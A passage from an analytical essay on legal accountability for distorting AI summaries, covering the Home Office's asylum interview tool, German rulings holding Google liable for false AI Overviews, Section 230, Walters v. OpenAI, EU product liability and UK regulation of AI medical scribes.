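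The sample is also small. If the Home Office chose the 203 summaries at random, a 15% failure rate would be compatible with a true rate of about 10% to 20%. That whole range is at or above the pilot's figure, so the live results are no evidence that the tool has improved.

The Open Rights Group estimated that specialists had checked 0.3% of the summaries produced. It assumed about 70,000 cases over four months, based on average monthly caseloads, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. That assumption seems too high, because the inspector reported that the entire backlog of cases awaiting a decision had fallen below 50,000 by November 2025. Specialists probably checked more than 0.3% of the summaries, but still a small minority on any plausible count.

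Caseworkers can report bad summaries to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Illingworth treats that number as evidence about the inbox rather than the summaries, because people under-report through every voluntary channel. Caseworkers also cannot report omissions they have not noticed.

It is also unclear whether the department has gained the time it expected. EIN reports the group's finding that monthly first decisions since April were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025. Staff turnover or a change in the mix of cases could explain the fall, so it is weak evidence against the tool.

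An accountable deployer should be able to explain how its system works, but the Home Office has disclosed little. It has withheld the prompt that instructs the model. In *Asylum* (2026), another ministerial answer, Mike Tapp said the department intended to publish its equality assessments later but had not decided whether to publish its data protection assessments. By October the Open Rights Group had obtained only redacted versions of these. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), a decision of 8 June, the information regulator, the ICO, allowed the department to withhold information about the pilot's evaluation under exemptions for policy-making and for material supplied in confidence.

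The Home Office may face outside scrutiny over its AI asylum tools. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays a report that the borders inspector asked the Open Rights Group for information while choosing topics for next year's inspections. The inspector would not confirm which topics were under consideration.

### The legal opinion of March 2026

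*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* makes the fullest legal case against the tool. The Open Rights Group commissioned this legal opinion from the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, and published it in March 2026. The barristers worked from public information, and several of their conclusions depend on information the Home Office has not disclosed. No court appears to have ruled on their arguments.

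The barristers base their central argument on *Karanakaran* (2000), in which the Court of Appeal held that an official deciding an asylum claim must take everything material into account. They think the official has to do this personally, so it is not enough that a model processed the whole transcript. If a summary leaves out a material fact and the official decides from the summary, she has failed to consider relevant evidence, and her decision may be unlawful. They accept that this problem does not arise if she also considers the full transcript properly.

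The Home Office maintains that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Norris told Parliament this and said that routine quality checks cover whether they have considered every document. In a separate answer, Norris wrote that AI does not make decisions on asylum applications. A Home Office spokesperson told WIRED much the same in October, adding that caseworkers cannot use the tools in isolation.

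If every caseworker follows that rule, the barristers' central argument fails. They doubt that caseworkers do, because a full reading would seem to leave the tool little time to save, an issue the section on human reviewers discusses. The existing quality checks may not settle whether caseworkers follow the rule, because the inspector found that some units were not carrying out the checks meant to test the quality reviewers' own work. A caseworker could also read both the transcript and the summary without comparing them, and so miss that the summary states as certain something the transcript left in doubt. According to the Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a June 2026 briefing, the Home Office does not require caseworkers to verify the tool's output against the source.

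The barristers also warn of decisions that rest on factual mistakes. In *E v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), the Court of Appeal held that a mistake of fact can make a decision unlawful if the true fact is objectively verifiable, the applicant did not cause the mistake, and it played a material part in the reasoning. A distorted summary could fit that test well, since the transcript shows what the applicant said, but it would be difficult to prove that the summary influenced the decision. A refusal letter that repeats an error found only in the summary would be strong evidence of this, much stronger than a caseworker's unexplained disbelief.

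Public bodies must also make reasonable inquiries before they act, a rule known as the *Tameside* duty after a 1976 case. The barristers argue that the high stakes in asylum make this duty more demanding, so the Home Office should have checked how often the tool errs, how it affects decisions, whether it disadvantages some groups, and whether something simpler would work. They suggest an index that would show the caseworker which paragraphs of the transcript mention torture, for example, without changing the applicant's words.

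When asked about accuracy, Norris cited the pilot's figures and said that a Cabinet Office evaluation team had agreed the methods. The barristers consider the pilot's test of decision quality inadequate, partly because they think it compared only how many decisions had the same outcome in each group. They seem to have misread it, since the Home Office describes its measure as a record of quality assessments, which suggests that reviewers judged whether the decisions were sound. The barristers' stronger criticism is that nobody appears to have tested whether the summaries contained the facts that mattered.

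They argue that, in fairness, applicants have a right to know that officials are using AI on their claims and to see the summary before the decision. Applicants or their lawyers can get the transcript and the audio recording, but not the summary. So if the summary leaves out an applicant's brother, the applicant, who is best placed to notice, has no chance to point it out. The Home Office says it does not tell applicants because the tool is an extra aid and caseworkers must still review the transcript.

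That reply is partly persuasive. Officials have always made private notes on long files, and fairness does not normally require them to show every note to the applicant. A court might see the summary as one more note. But a caseworker bases her own notes on her reading of the transcript. She may read the AI summary first, and it may then influence what she looks for in the transcript. The Home Office also supplies the summaries to caseworkers across the country, so one recurring fault could affect many applicants.

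Equality law also requires the Home Office to consider in advance how a policy will affect people of different races, sexes and religions, among other groups. The tool might summarise some applicants' stories less accurately than others', for instance because of how an interpreter translates their words. Norris said that the department completed an equality assessment before the pilots began. The barristers reply that they cannot tell whether the assessment was adequate because it has not been published. The pilot found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but the Home Office acknowledged that the pilot was too small to test every group.

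### A wrong summary beside a correct transcript

Data protection law deals most directly with the summary itself. The UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) puts the main duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. For asylum files, that is the Home Office. The UK GDPR's accuracy principle requires controllers to keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. The Data Protection Act 2018 defines "inaccurate" as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact".

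The word "misleading" matters for omissions such as the one in the invented summary, where "She did not report it" is true but misleading without the reason. Article 16 of the UK GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate data rectified and incomplete data completed, taking account of what the data is for. The applicant could ask the Home Office to restore the reason or attach a statement of her own.

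The summary is personal data in its own right, and the Home Office made it so that officials could find out what the applicant said without starting from the transcript. That weakens an argument the department might make, that the file as a whole is accurate because it also contains the correct transcript. The EU's Court of Justice tied accuracy to purpose in *Nowak* (2017), which concerned a trainee accountant's exam script. The court explained that a candidate's wrong answers do not make the script inaccurate, because its purpose is to record what he knew. It would be inaccurate if somebody had mixed up the scripts and credited him with another candidate's answers. UK courts can still draw on that reasoning. By the same logic, an interview summary is inaccurate if it misreports the applicant's testimony, even if the men who followed her really were police.

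The barristers think the Home Office breaches these rules whenever the tool misstates someone's personal data, and also if the department does not tell applicants about the tool or let them correct its output. Their claim about errors may go too far. The accuracy principle requires reasonable steps, so a court would probably consider how the department checks summaries and how quickly it corrects them, as well as whether a summary was wrong. An exemption for immigration control can also suspend many data protection rights where exercising them would be likely to prejudice that control, but the barristers could not see how correcting a summary would do so.

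In practice, an applicant has to know about a summary before she can ask anyone to correct it. She could request a copy of her personal data, which the Home Office must normally supply within a month. In *YS* (2014), a case about Dutch residence permits, the Court of Justice held that this right covers the facts about an applicant in an official's internal memo, but not the official's legal analysis. An interview summary ought to be mostly such facts. But Illingworth quotes Anna Turley, who succeeded Norris, as saying that applicants "are not specifically told AI has been used", so few will request a summary they have no reason to think exists. A correction made after a refusal does not reverse the decision, and the applicant still has to appeal or go to court.

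### What a deployer cannot inspect or repair

The Home Office controls the use of the tool, but outside companies built much of it. The department developed both asylum tools with Methods Analytics, according to the Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment*, and reaches OpenAI's model through Microsoft's cloud service. When the group asked about the model's training data, the department said this was proprietary information belonging to the organisations that created it. The Home Office can rewrite the prompt, add references to the transcript, switch to another model or withdraw the tool, but it cannot retrain GPT-4o to preserve doubts. It also probably cannot find out why the model dropped a particular doubt.

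In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled on South Wales Police's use of facial recognition software. The manufacturer had refused, for commercial reasons, to disclose details that would have helped show whether the software was biased. The judges thought the refusal might be understandable, but held that the force still had to satisfy its own equality duty, which it could not delegate. If courts apply the same reasoning to summaries, a department will remain answerable for buying a model it cannot inspect.

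This is less harsh than it sounds for a large ministry, which can test a summariser without access to the model's inner workings. The Home Office has thousands of transcripts and specialists who can compare summaries with them, and it can refuse to buy a tool that fails. A small medical practice or law firm has neither the staff to run such a test nor the purchasing power to demand changes. If hundreds of small deployers use the same product, each may see an occasional odd sentence and correct it, but only the supplier could learn that the same fault affects them all.

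## The view that the company supplying the system is accountable

A clinic that notices a recurring fault in its AI scribe usually has to ask the supplier to fix it, and people who would hold the supplier accountable start their argument there. The supplier's system wrote the words, and the supplier can change how it writes them for every customer at once by retraining the model, switching to another or adding a step that compares each draft with its source. The person who signs the record can only correct drafts one at a time. The supplier also chose to sell the system for restating records and earns money from that use.

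Deployers often control part of the prompt, so the claim that only the supplier can change how the system writes is slightly too strong. In tests by Du and colleagues, instructions to preserve doubts helped, but many errors remained. A clinic can do little about the remaining errors except check for them.

A system may also have several suppliers, as the Home Office's asylum tool does. OpenAI can change the model the tool uses, but it did not decide what the model is instructed to do with an interview.

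### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The economic argument for supplier liability comes from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. One way is to make the "cheapest cost avoider" pay, the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost.

Calabresi asked which party should bear the cost of an accident so that somebody has a reason to act. This is a different question from whether anyone was careless. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. Under that test, several parties or none may be negligent.

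Suppose, using invented figures, that 500 medical practices use the same AI scribe, and that its omission of doubts causes £600,000 of harm a year. The supplier could fix the fault for £300,000. Each practice could catch the errors by spending £2,000 a year on extra checking, or £1 million between them. If the practices are liable, each expects to pay £1,200 a year in damages. That is less than the checking would cost, so a practice that considers only money will pay the damages and leave the fault alone. If the supplier is liable, it will fix the fault, because the £300,000 repair costs less than the £600,000 a year it would otherwise pay in damages.

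In theory the practices could pay for the fix themselves, at £600 each, but they would first have to discover that they all have the same problem.

A one-off error can cost the customer less to correct than it would cost the supplier to prevent. If a summary leaves out the arrest of an applicant's brother, a caseworker with the transcript open might restore it in a few minutes. To prevent the omission, the supplier would need a system that can identify which facts decide asylum claims, and it may not know that a customer is using its model for asylum. Calabresi's argument therefore works best for faults that recur across many customers. It also assumes that somebody can estimate each side's costs and how often human checking succeeds.

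### The Munich ruling against Google

On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich held Google directly responsible for two false summaries in AI Overviews, the generated texts that Google displays above its search results (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26). The claimants were a publishing house, which runs the online shop Verlagshaus24, and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines on technology and history.

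On 20 January 2026, a Google search for the shop's name and "Betrugsmasche" (German for a scam) produced an overview that began with "Yes". Google's autocomplete had suggested the search term. According to the overview, the business was known for dubious practices, lured customers into subscriptions they did not know they were buying, demanded money from people who had already paid, and often changed its name. The overview also included advice not to pay unjustified demands and to send objections by registered post. Six days later, another search produced a second version, which added a claim about unexpected bills for "Premium Gold" packages after telephone calls.

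The overviews had merged the publishers with other companies. The first source cited in both was an article in which a law firm warned about a different business, and it did not mention the publishers. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the companies named in the overviews. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the publishers proved this with an affidavit from the German publishers' and booksellers' association. Google offered no substantial evidence against it.

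Google submitted unfavourable customer reviews, some about subscriptions that people had paid for but not received. The judges replied that unhappy customers are not evidence of a subscription trap. Because the factual accusations were so damaging, Google had to show that most of them were true, which the anonymous reviews did not do.

The publishers complained to Google by email on 2 February. Google answered the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they then used. A similar overview appeared on 10 February, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. By the time of the judgment, the overview had changed and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The system could therefore keep the two businesses apart, though the judges thought the old text might return.

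#### Why the judges called it a new statement

German courts had long treated search engines leniently. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, held that an operator need only act once someone alerts it to an obvious violation. A search engine cannot investigate every page it lists, and people could hardly use the internet without search engines.

The Munich judges declined to extend this to AI Overviews. Google's system had summarised the results in its own words and under its own headings, starting with a "Yes" to the searcher's suspicion. Above all, the overviews contained claims that appeared in none of the search results. The judges attributed those claims to Google because Google had introduced the system and only Google could influence its algorithms.

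They also thought Google could check an overview by comparing it with its source pages, without contacting the websites' owners. For other records, this is called a test of faithfulness. It would have caught this error, since the cited article did not mention the publishers. They did not accept that AI Overviews are necessary to the internet in the way search is, because a list of links already makes the mass of information usable.

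Their remaining argument was that the publishers had no one else to sue. The law firm had written accurately about another company, and the other websites had not made the false connection either. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, someone harmed by a less obvious one would have no effective remedy. The same problem can arise whenever a restatement changes an accurate record, because whoever wrote the record has done nothing wrong.

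Google argued that its users know AI makes mistakes and can follow the links to check. The judges agreed that users could check, but held that someone who makes a false statement remains liable even if further research would expose it. German press law similarly protects people against false headlines, because some readers see only the front page. The overview made sense by itself and gave no sign that it might be unreliable, so users had little reason to look further. The judges added that a summary would be much less useful if everyone had to read all the sources anyway.

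This reasoning is persuasive when applied to the public, but less so when applied to a caseworker or lawyer whose job includes reading the source. Even then, it matters who the error harms. An asylum applicant cannot make an official open the transcript, just as the publishers could not make anybody click on a link.

#### What the ruling does not decide

The judges ordered Google to stop, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach, but awarded no damages. Under the German law of interference, a person can obtain such an order without showing fault, whereas claiming compensation for the same false statement would normally require it. *LG München I* is therefore strong support for a supplier's duty to correct errors, but weaker support for a duty to compensate people for them.

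The ruling also leaves open whether Google's duty to check an overview begins only after a complaint. The judges considered this question but did not need to decide it because the publishers had complained twice. They did reject the idea that Google could ignore anything short of an obvious violation after a complaint.

Two of the publishers' claims failed. One concerned a statement that they worked with a debt collection firm. The judges did not consider it damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers had not disproved it. The judges also refused to ban the statement that the publishers sold subscriptions in a dubious way, because they found it in neither overview. That is puzzling, since the first overview, as LG München I reproduces it, ends with a warning about a known scheme for selling subscriptions that way.

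Google announced on 12 June that it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). The company said the case was about "specific and narrow errors", not how AI Overviews work in general. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* notes that Google did not explain how it distinguishes the two. No appeal decision has been reported since, so the ruling remains an interim order from a court of first instance.

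### Other German courts

A court in Aachen followed the Munich reasoning on 24 September 2026. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that the claimant was a doctor who had recently left a post as professor at a university hospital. A colleague searched for the doctor's name together with the German word for a release from duties. AI Mode, Google's chatbot-like search feature, answered that the doctor had been suspended and convicted of a crime, and had fought several cases in the labour courts. All of this concerned another former professor.

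Google declined to act when the doctor wrote to it, and again when his lawyer did. The judges thought Google could easily have checked the statements, and wrote that it would have found them false if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI. That check may not always work, since a model can repeat its mistake, but in this case the sources described a different man.

LG Berlin II (2026) ruled in Google's favour on 1 June, four days after the Munich ruling. A perfume company had objected to AI answers that listed cheap imitations of its scents by brand name. The Berlin judges held that Google did not steer the content of the answers and merely supplied the technical means to present what other websites said.

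The German law firm Grünecker's article *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) presents the two rulings as competing views of AI search and suggests that the Berlin one may better reflect how it works in practice. The rulings conflict less than this implies. The Berlin judges were deciding whether Google had "used" a trademark, not who answers for a falsehood. Under EU law, using a trademark requires control over the use and a link with the company's own commercial communication. The facts also differed. According to LG Berlin II, the answers summarised websites that did compare the perfumes with imitations, whereas the Munich overviews made claims that none of the linked pages contained.

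A Frankfurt court nearly ruled on the question in September 2025, when plastic surgeons sued over an AI overview of penis enlargement. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* reports that the judges thought a false overview could be unlawful in principle, but found this one "ultimately not false" when read as a whole.

In all these disputes Google was both supplier and deployer, since it built the system and displayed the text to the public under its own name. But the Home Office decides to produce an asylum summary and shows it to its own staff. A court that followed the Munich reasoning might attribute the summary to the Home Office rather than to OpenAI, because the Home Office introduced the tool and offers it to caseworkers. The argument that only Google controlled the algorithms would instead support attributing the summary to OpenAI, as the supplier. The Munich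 judges had no reason to say which consideration matters more, because both applied to Google.

### Rules that protect those who pass on others' words

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act (1996) protects online services from liability for what other people say. A court may not treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information that came from "another information content provider". The protection does not apply if the service was even partly responsible for creating or developing the information.

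Whether Section 230 protects a company from liability for a generated summary depends on whose information the summary is. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man sued Google because a search extract placed his name directly after words about indecency with a child, which came from a different case listed on the same page. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google, which had only displayed pieces of someone else's text. Google had retrieved the text rather than generated it, though the missing context made the extract misleading.

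Rewriting is harder to defend. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), another federal appeals court gave the example of a website operator who deletes "not" from a message saying that somebody "did not steal the artwork". The operator has helped to create the libel and loses its protection. An AI summary that turns "might be police" into "were police" makes the same sort of change, although nobody intended it.

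Suppliers can also point to the statute's definition of protected services, which includes providers of software tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", since a summary is a digest. When the US Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated poetry and polemics go beyond such digesting and so lack protection. By that standard, a faithful summary might still be protected. But the definition only determines which services may rely on Section 230. A supplier would still have to show that the harmful information came from somebody else.

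The sensible test would be whether the summary is faithful to its source. If an interview contains a false accusation and the summary repeats it accurately, the harm comes from the person who made the accusation. If the accusation appears only in the summary, no other information content provider supplied it. US law on generated text is unsettled, and a court could protect more or less than this test would.

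The Digital Services Act now contains the EU's protections for intermediaries, which are companies that transmit, temporarily store or host information for others. A host is not liable for illegal material that a user has stored with it, provided it does not know about the material and removes it promptly once it does. The Munich judges refused Google this protection because it had done more than host. A company that stores a clinic's transcript could probably claim the protection for the transcript. Its argument would be much weaker for a sentence the model had changed in the summary, because the clinic did not supply the summary.

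### *Walters v. OpenAI* and the case for suppliers

The best-known American ruling in a supplier's favour concerned a summary of a court document. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist who wrote about guns, gave ChatGPT a link to a complaint that a gun rights group had filed against Washington State's attorney general, and asked for a summary. ChatGPT first responded that it could not open the link, but then produced a summary in which the group accused Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, of embezzling its money. Walters had no part in the lawsuit, which had nothing to do with embezzlement.

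Riehl soon established that the story was false and did not publish it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, ruled for the company without a trial. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact. OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong, the program had shown Riehl a message that it could not open the document, and he had a copy of the real complaint.

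The warnings also helped OpenAI on the question of fault. Walters had not shown what a careful company would have done differently, and Cason gave weight to OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and warn users about them. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. He had also suffered no financial loss, so the claim would have been weak even without the warnings.

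The decision is hard to extend to records that people rely on. Riehl, the only reader, was suspicious and had the original. A caseworker may see a warning on her screen, but the next official who opens the file might see only the summary. The warning would protect that official only if it stayed with the text, and it still would not identify which sentence is wrong.

In two other disputes, readers allegedly believed an AI answer. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview that said the state's attorney general was suing it for deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies. Wolf River said customers had cancelled contracts as a result, a kind of loss that Walters could not show.

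The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac lost a concert in December 2025 after a Google AI Overview wrongly described him as a sex offender, apparently because it had confused him with another man of the same surname. The First Nation that had booked him later apologised, and MacIsaac sued Google. Neither Wolf River nor MacIsaac could have checked the text before it harmed them, and their customers and hosts may have had no particular reason to check it.

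Suppliers can object that they are not always able to check a summary against its source. Google can do this with public websites, but a company that provides a model for a hospital or ministry may have no right to see the confidential files. It also cannot know which omissions matter in every profession. Grünecker warns that broad liability could lead companies to restrict what their systems will say. Some might stop offering summaries of medical or legal records, even to clinics that check them carefully.

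These points are good reasons not to make a supplier pay for every mistake. They have less force once a customer has reported a fault with an example, because the supplier then has the information it lacked. Judges in both Munich and Aachen gave weight to what Google had failed to do after such a report.

### Two older disputes about restating official data

Courts have held companies responsible for how they re-present official information since long before generative AI. In 1964 a Bonanza Air Lines plane crashed on its approach to Las Vegas, killing all 29 people on board. The crew was using a chart made by Jeppesen, which turned the US government's written landing procedures into graphics for pilots.

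In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), a dispute between an airline's insurer and a chart maker, a federal appeals court upheld the finding that an airport approach chart was a defective product, although its words and figures were correct. The chart showed the approach from above and from the side in two drawings that seemed to be on the same scale, but the view from above covered 15 miles from the airport and the side view covered only three. Pilots bought the chart because they could understand it at a glance, and the defect was in the drawings, which Jeppesen had added to the official data.

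People buy AI summaries for much the same reason. A summary in which every sentence is accurate can still mislead by omission, as in "She did not report it", and *Jeppesen* suggests that a supplier cannot always defend itself by showing that the separate facts are right. The analogy is limited because Jeppesen sold thousands of identical charts that it could inspect in advance, whereas a model writes a new text each time. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the same court refused to apply product liability to an encyclopedia of mushrooms whose readers had become seriously ill. The court compared charts to a compass, a tool that people use for its technical accuracy, but treated the book as a vehicle for ideas. A drafted clinical note is partly a technical tool and partly a vehicle for ideas.

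In the German case, which involved simpler software, a business information portal automatically collected official notices about companies and republished them as profiles. It wrongly reported that one company faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets, because the software had matched a notice to the wrong firm. In February 2024 a regional court in Kiel held the portal's operator directly responsible. The operator had chosen to run a fully automated system, so it could not escape responsibility on the grounds that no employee had made the mistake.

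The Kiel ruling supports the Munich view that an automated restatement is attributable to the company that publishes it. The ruling is weaker support for holding the software's maker accountable when someone else publishes the result, because the portal acted as a deployer, like Air Canada with its chatbot in *Moffatt*.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

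Suppose an AI scribe turns "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia" and the patient is injured by treatment she did not need. She could claim against the company that made the scribe, and perhaps also the maker of the underlying model, which the directive treats as a component. The doctor's failure to notice the change would not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, although the manufacturer could try to recover some of the money from the clinic. A contract between the supplier and the clinic could not take away her claim.

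Proving a defect could still be difficult. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and courts can consider how the supplier presented it, including any warnings. The directive gives claimants some help. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. A court must also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely.

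The company could also argue that a bad summary is not a product. The directive's preamble excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book. In *Krone* (2021), a case under the older directive, a reader was injured after an Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A patient would answer that the software that wrote the note is defective, not just the note. That seems the better reading, since the directive would otherwise cover little of what generative AI does, but no court has had a chance to rule on it.

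The larger limitation is the kind of harm the directive covers. It compensates people for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover damage to reputation, purely financial losses, breaches of privacy or discrimination, and companies cannot claim at all. The Munich publishers would have had no case under it, and neither would the Aachen doctor unless he had become ill. An asylum applicant refused by an EU country because of a distorted summary would have the same difficulty. The directive does not apply in Britain, so it would not help an applicant to the Home Office either.

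In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove fault for harm caused by AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. People whose losses fall outside the product liability rules therefore have to rely mostly on national law, as the publishers did in Munich.

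## The view that summarising is clerical work and needs no special oversight

Courts usually deal with a distortion after it has harmed someone. Regulators could act earlier by requiring suppliers to show that a tool restates records faithfully before they sell it. Regulators in Britain, the European Union and the United States have mostly decided not to require this of tools that only summarise, because they regard summarising as clerical work. People who hold this view would still hold a doctor accountable for what she signs, as she has always been for letters her secretary typed, and they see no reason to create new duties when software does the secretary's job.

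### The case for leaving summaries alone

On this view, a summary of a consultation repeats what the doctor and patient have just said, whereas a diagnostic program gives the doctor new information. In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), the trade association techUK similarly argues that most AI scribes are administrative tools that make no clinical decisions, and objects to regulating them like algorithms that read medical images.

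The doctor also reads the draft before it enters the patient's notes. She can correct it while she still remembers the conversation, so she is better placed than a regulator to judge whether that note is right.

Doctors' own notes contain errors too. A doctor who writes up a clinic from memory at the end of the day will forget things, so an AI scribe that makes some mistakes could still produce better notes. In that case, strict rules would delay an improvement. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to hospitals that the medicines regulator also signed, says that scribes could free up time for extra appointments and so help reduce waiting times.

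The comparison with human notes is fair, but it supports testing scribes against human notes, which none of the British, European or American rules requires. The claim that a summary adds no judgment is weaker. It is true only in the sense that a summary need not recommend a treatment or a decision. Whoever writes one still has to choose what to leave out and how to word the rest, and that takes some view of what matters. A clerk who condenses the invented asylum interview, for example, has to decide whether to include the brother's arrest.

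### From a digital textbook to a summarised consultation

Under British law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to be used for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. The maker's label, instructions and promotional material establish this "intended purpose". Makers of medical devices must meet safety and performance requirements, monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents. These duties do not apply to software without an intended medical purpose, even if doctors use it throughout the working day.

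The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applied this law to AI scribes on 29 July 2026, in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*. It first considers software that reproduces a medical text in digital form. This software is not a device, even if a doctor uses the text to diagnose a disease, because its only purpose is to reproduce the text. The MHRA then explains that decision-support software that merely supplies reference information may also fall outside the rules, because the doctor ultimately relies on her own knowledge.

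The third case is software that summarises a meeting between clinical experts. The MHRA accepts that such a summary may be valuable for clinical decisions, but does not consider documenting a meeting a medical purpose in itself. The guidance then covers two scribe tools, one that transcribes a consultation (Example 1) and one that summarises a consultation (Example 2). Neither is a medical device, provided that the maker does not intend it to offer clinical suggestions or anything else beyond what doctor and patient discussed.

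The MHRA's reasoning is consistent as an argument about purpose, and its conclusion does not depend on the summary being accurate. The guidance can therefore treat a digital textbook and a summarised consultation alike, although only the consultation is likely to be distorted. The digital textbook contains the same words as the printed one, so a simple comparison would expose any difference. A summary contains new words, and somebody has to judge whether they mean the same thing as the original.

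The exemption also covers much more than doctors checking notes of their own consultations. Example 5 is a tool that drafts discharge summaries and letters, partly from the patient's existing electronic record. The doctor who reviews such a draft may have had no part in much of the care it describes, so she would have to read the record to check it properly.

The MHRA acknowledges that generative AI is well known to hallucinate and that this could have broad effects in scribes. It expects manufacturers to reduce the risk through design before relying on warnings. It also holds that unintended outputs do not in themselves give a product a new purpose. A scribe is therefore a device if its maker designed it to suggest diagnoses, but not merely because it occasionally inserts one by mistake. The guidance does not cover non-device products, so its advice on hallucination creates no enforceable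 duty for the maker of the scribe in Example 2.

### Identical scribes with different advertisements

Example 7 in the guidance is a scribe "identical in function" to the one in Example 2. It is a medical device only because its manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes".

British law sorts devices into classes by risk, and a maker needs certification from an outside body for Class IIa and above. The MHRA puts software in Class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis", which includes software whose maker claims that it supports a clinician in diagnostic tasks. The scribe in Example 7 would probably meet that description. Two hospitals could then be running the same program, one with an outside certificate and the other with no device regulation, because of a claim on a website.

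There are good reasons to take such claims seriously. A doctor who has read that a scribe guides diagnosis may look to it for guidance. The rule also stops companies from selling a medical product as office software. In Example 6, a scribe that offers "generated insights", which can include diagnoses, counts as a device despite the maker's disclaimers. Classifying products by what the technology can do would be unworkable, since almost any large language model can suggest a diagnosis if asked.

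These reasons justify applying the rules to a product when its maker makes a medical claim, but they don't justify exempting a product when its maker makes no such claim. If an AI scribe changes "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia", the patient faces the same risk whatever its maker claims.

The guidance also has no example of a scribe that files unreviewed summaries and does nothing else. Every exempt example includes human review. The tool in Example 8 saves its transcripts without a doctor's approval, but it also orders tests by itself, and the MHRA's explanation focuses on those clinical actions.

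### The end of the NHS registration rule

NHS England keeps a registry of scribe suppliers to help hospitals choose. Until July 2026, a supplier could join only if it had registered its product with the MHRA as a Class I device, according to the Royal College of Physicians, the professional body for hospital doctors. The registry remains, but the new guidance undercut that rule because a scribe like the one in Example 2 is not a device of any class.

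techUK welcomed the change. It described device classification for scribes as a cautious, interim position, and pointed out that the guidance only clarifies existing law. Hospitals can still insist on device status when they buy a scribe. techUK also objected to a framework that imposes "identical requirements" on a scribe and an image-reading algorithm, but the old NHS rule had not done that. Class I is the lowest class and needs no outside certification, whereas an algorithm that makes diagnoses from images would normally be in Class IIa or higher.

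Patients may have lost less than critics fear, because under the old rule suppliers largely vouched for their own products. A Class I registration did not prove that anyone had measured how faithful a scribe's notes were. The main change is that suppliers no longer have the duties device makers owe after sale, such as reporting serious incidents.

The Royal College of Physicians rejects the idea that AI scribes are clerical. It calls them "inference machines" because they select what is important enough to include in a summary. If that summary informs diagnosis or treatment, the college argues, the software is in effect providing decision support. It also objects that similar products may now face different rules because of how companies market them, as Examples 2 and 7 confirm. The college still wants scribes to work with electronic records and help doctors order the right tests. Its digital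 health lead, Anne Kinderlerer, warned that weak rules now could lead to failures and then to harsher restrictions.

The college's most important objection concerns accountability. If a scribe leaves something out and a patient is harmed, the college expects responsibility to fall more heavily on clinicians and hospital trusts, because the supplier no longer shares it within a regulated framework. The NHS England letter supports this view. Under the letter, users remain responsible for reviewing and approving a scribe's output before anyone relies on it. Hospital boards are expected to train staff, consider automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), monitor the tool and negotiate contracts that let them deal with changes when the supplier updates its model.

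techUK is right that the guidance does not change the doctor's duty to check. But the doctor and the hospital now carry their duties without a regulated manufacturer beside them, and a hospital has to obtain by contract what device law would have given it.

Many of the people who would do the checking doubt that they can. *AI scribes*, a news report in the medical journal BMJ, describes doctors and patient advocates as dismayed that the system relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. Experts also raised "lossy compression", in which a scribe discards sound it treats as nonessential before transcribing the rest. A quiet "I think" discarded at that stage would not appear in the transcript.

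### "Neutral summaries" in the European Union

The main duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. An annex lists the uses that count as high-risk, such as helping officials examine asylum applications and helping judges research and interpret facts and law. Suppliers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on accuracy and human oversight, among others. But Article 6(3) lets a supplier exempt a system with a listed use if it performs only a limited task and does not profile people.

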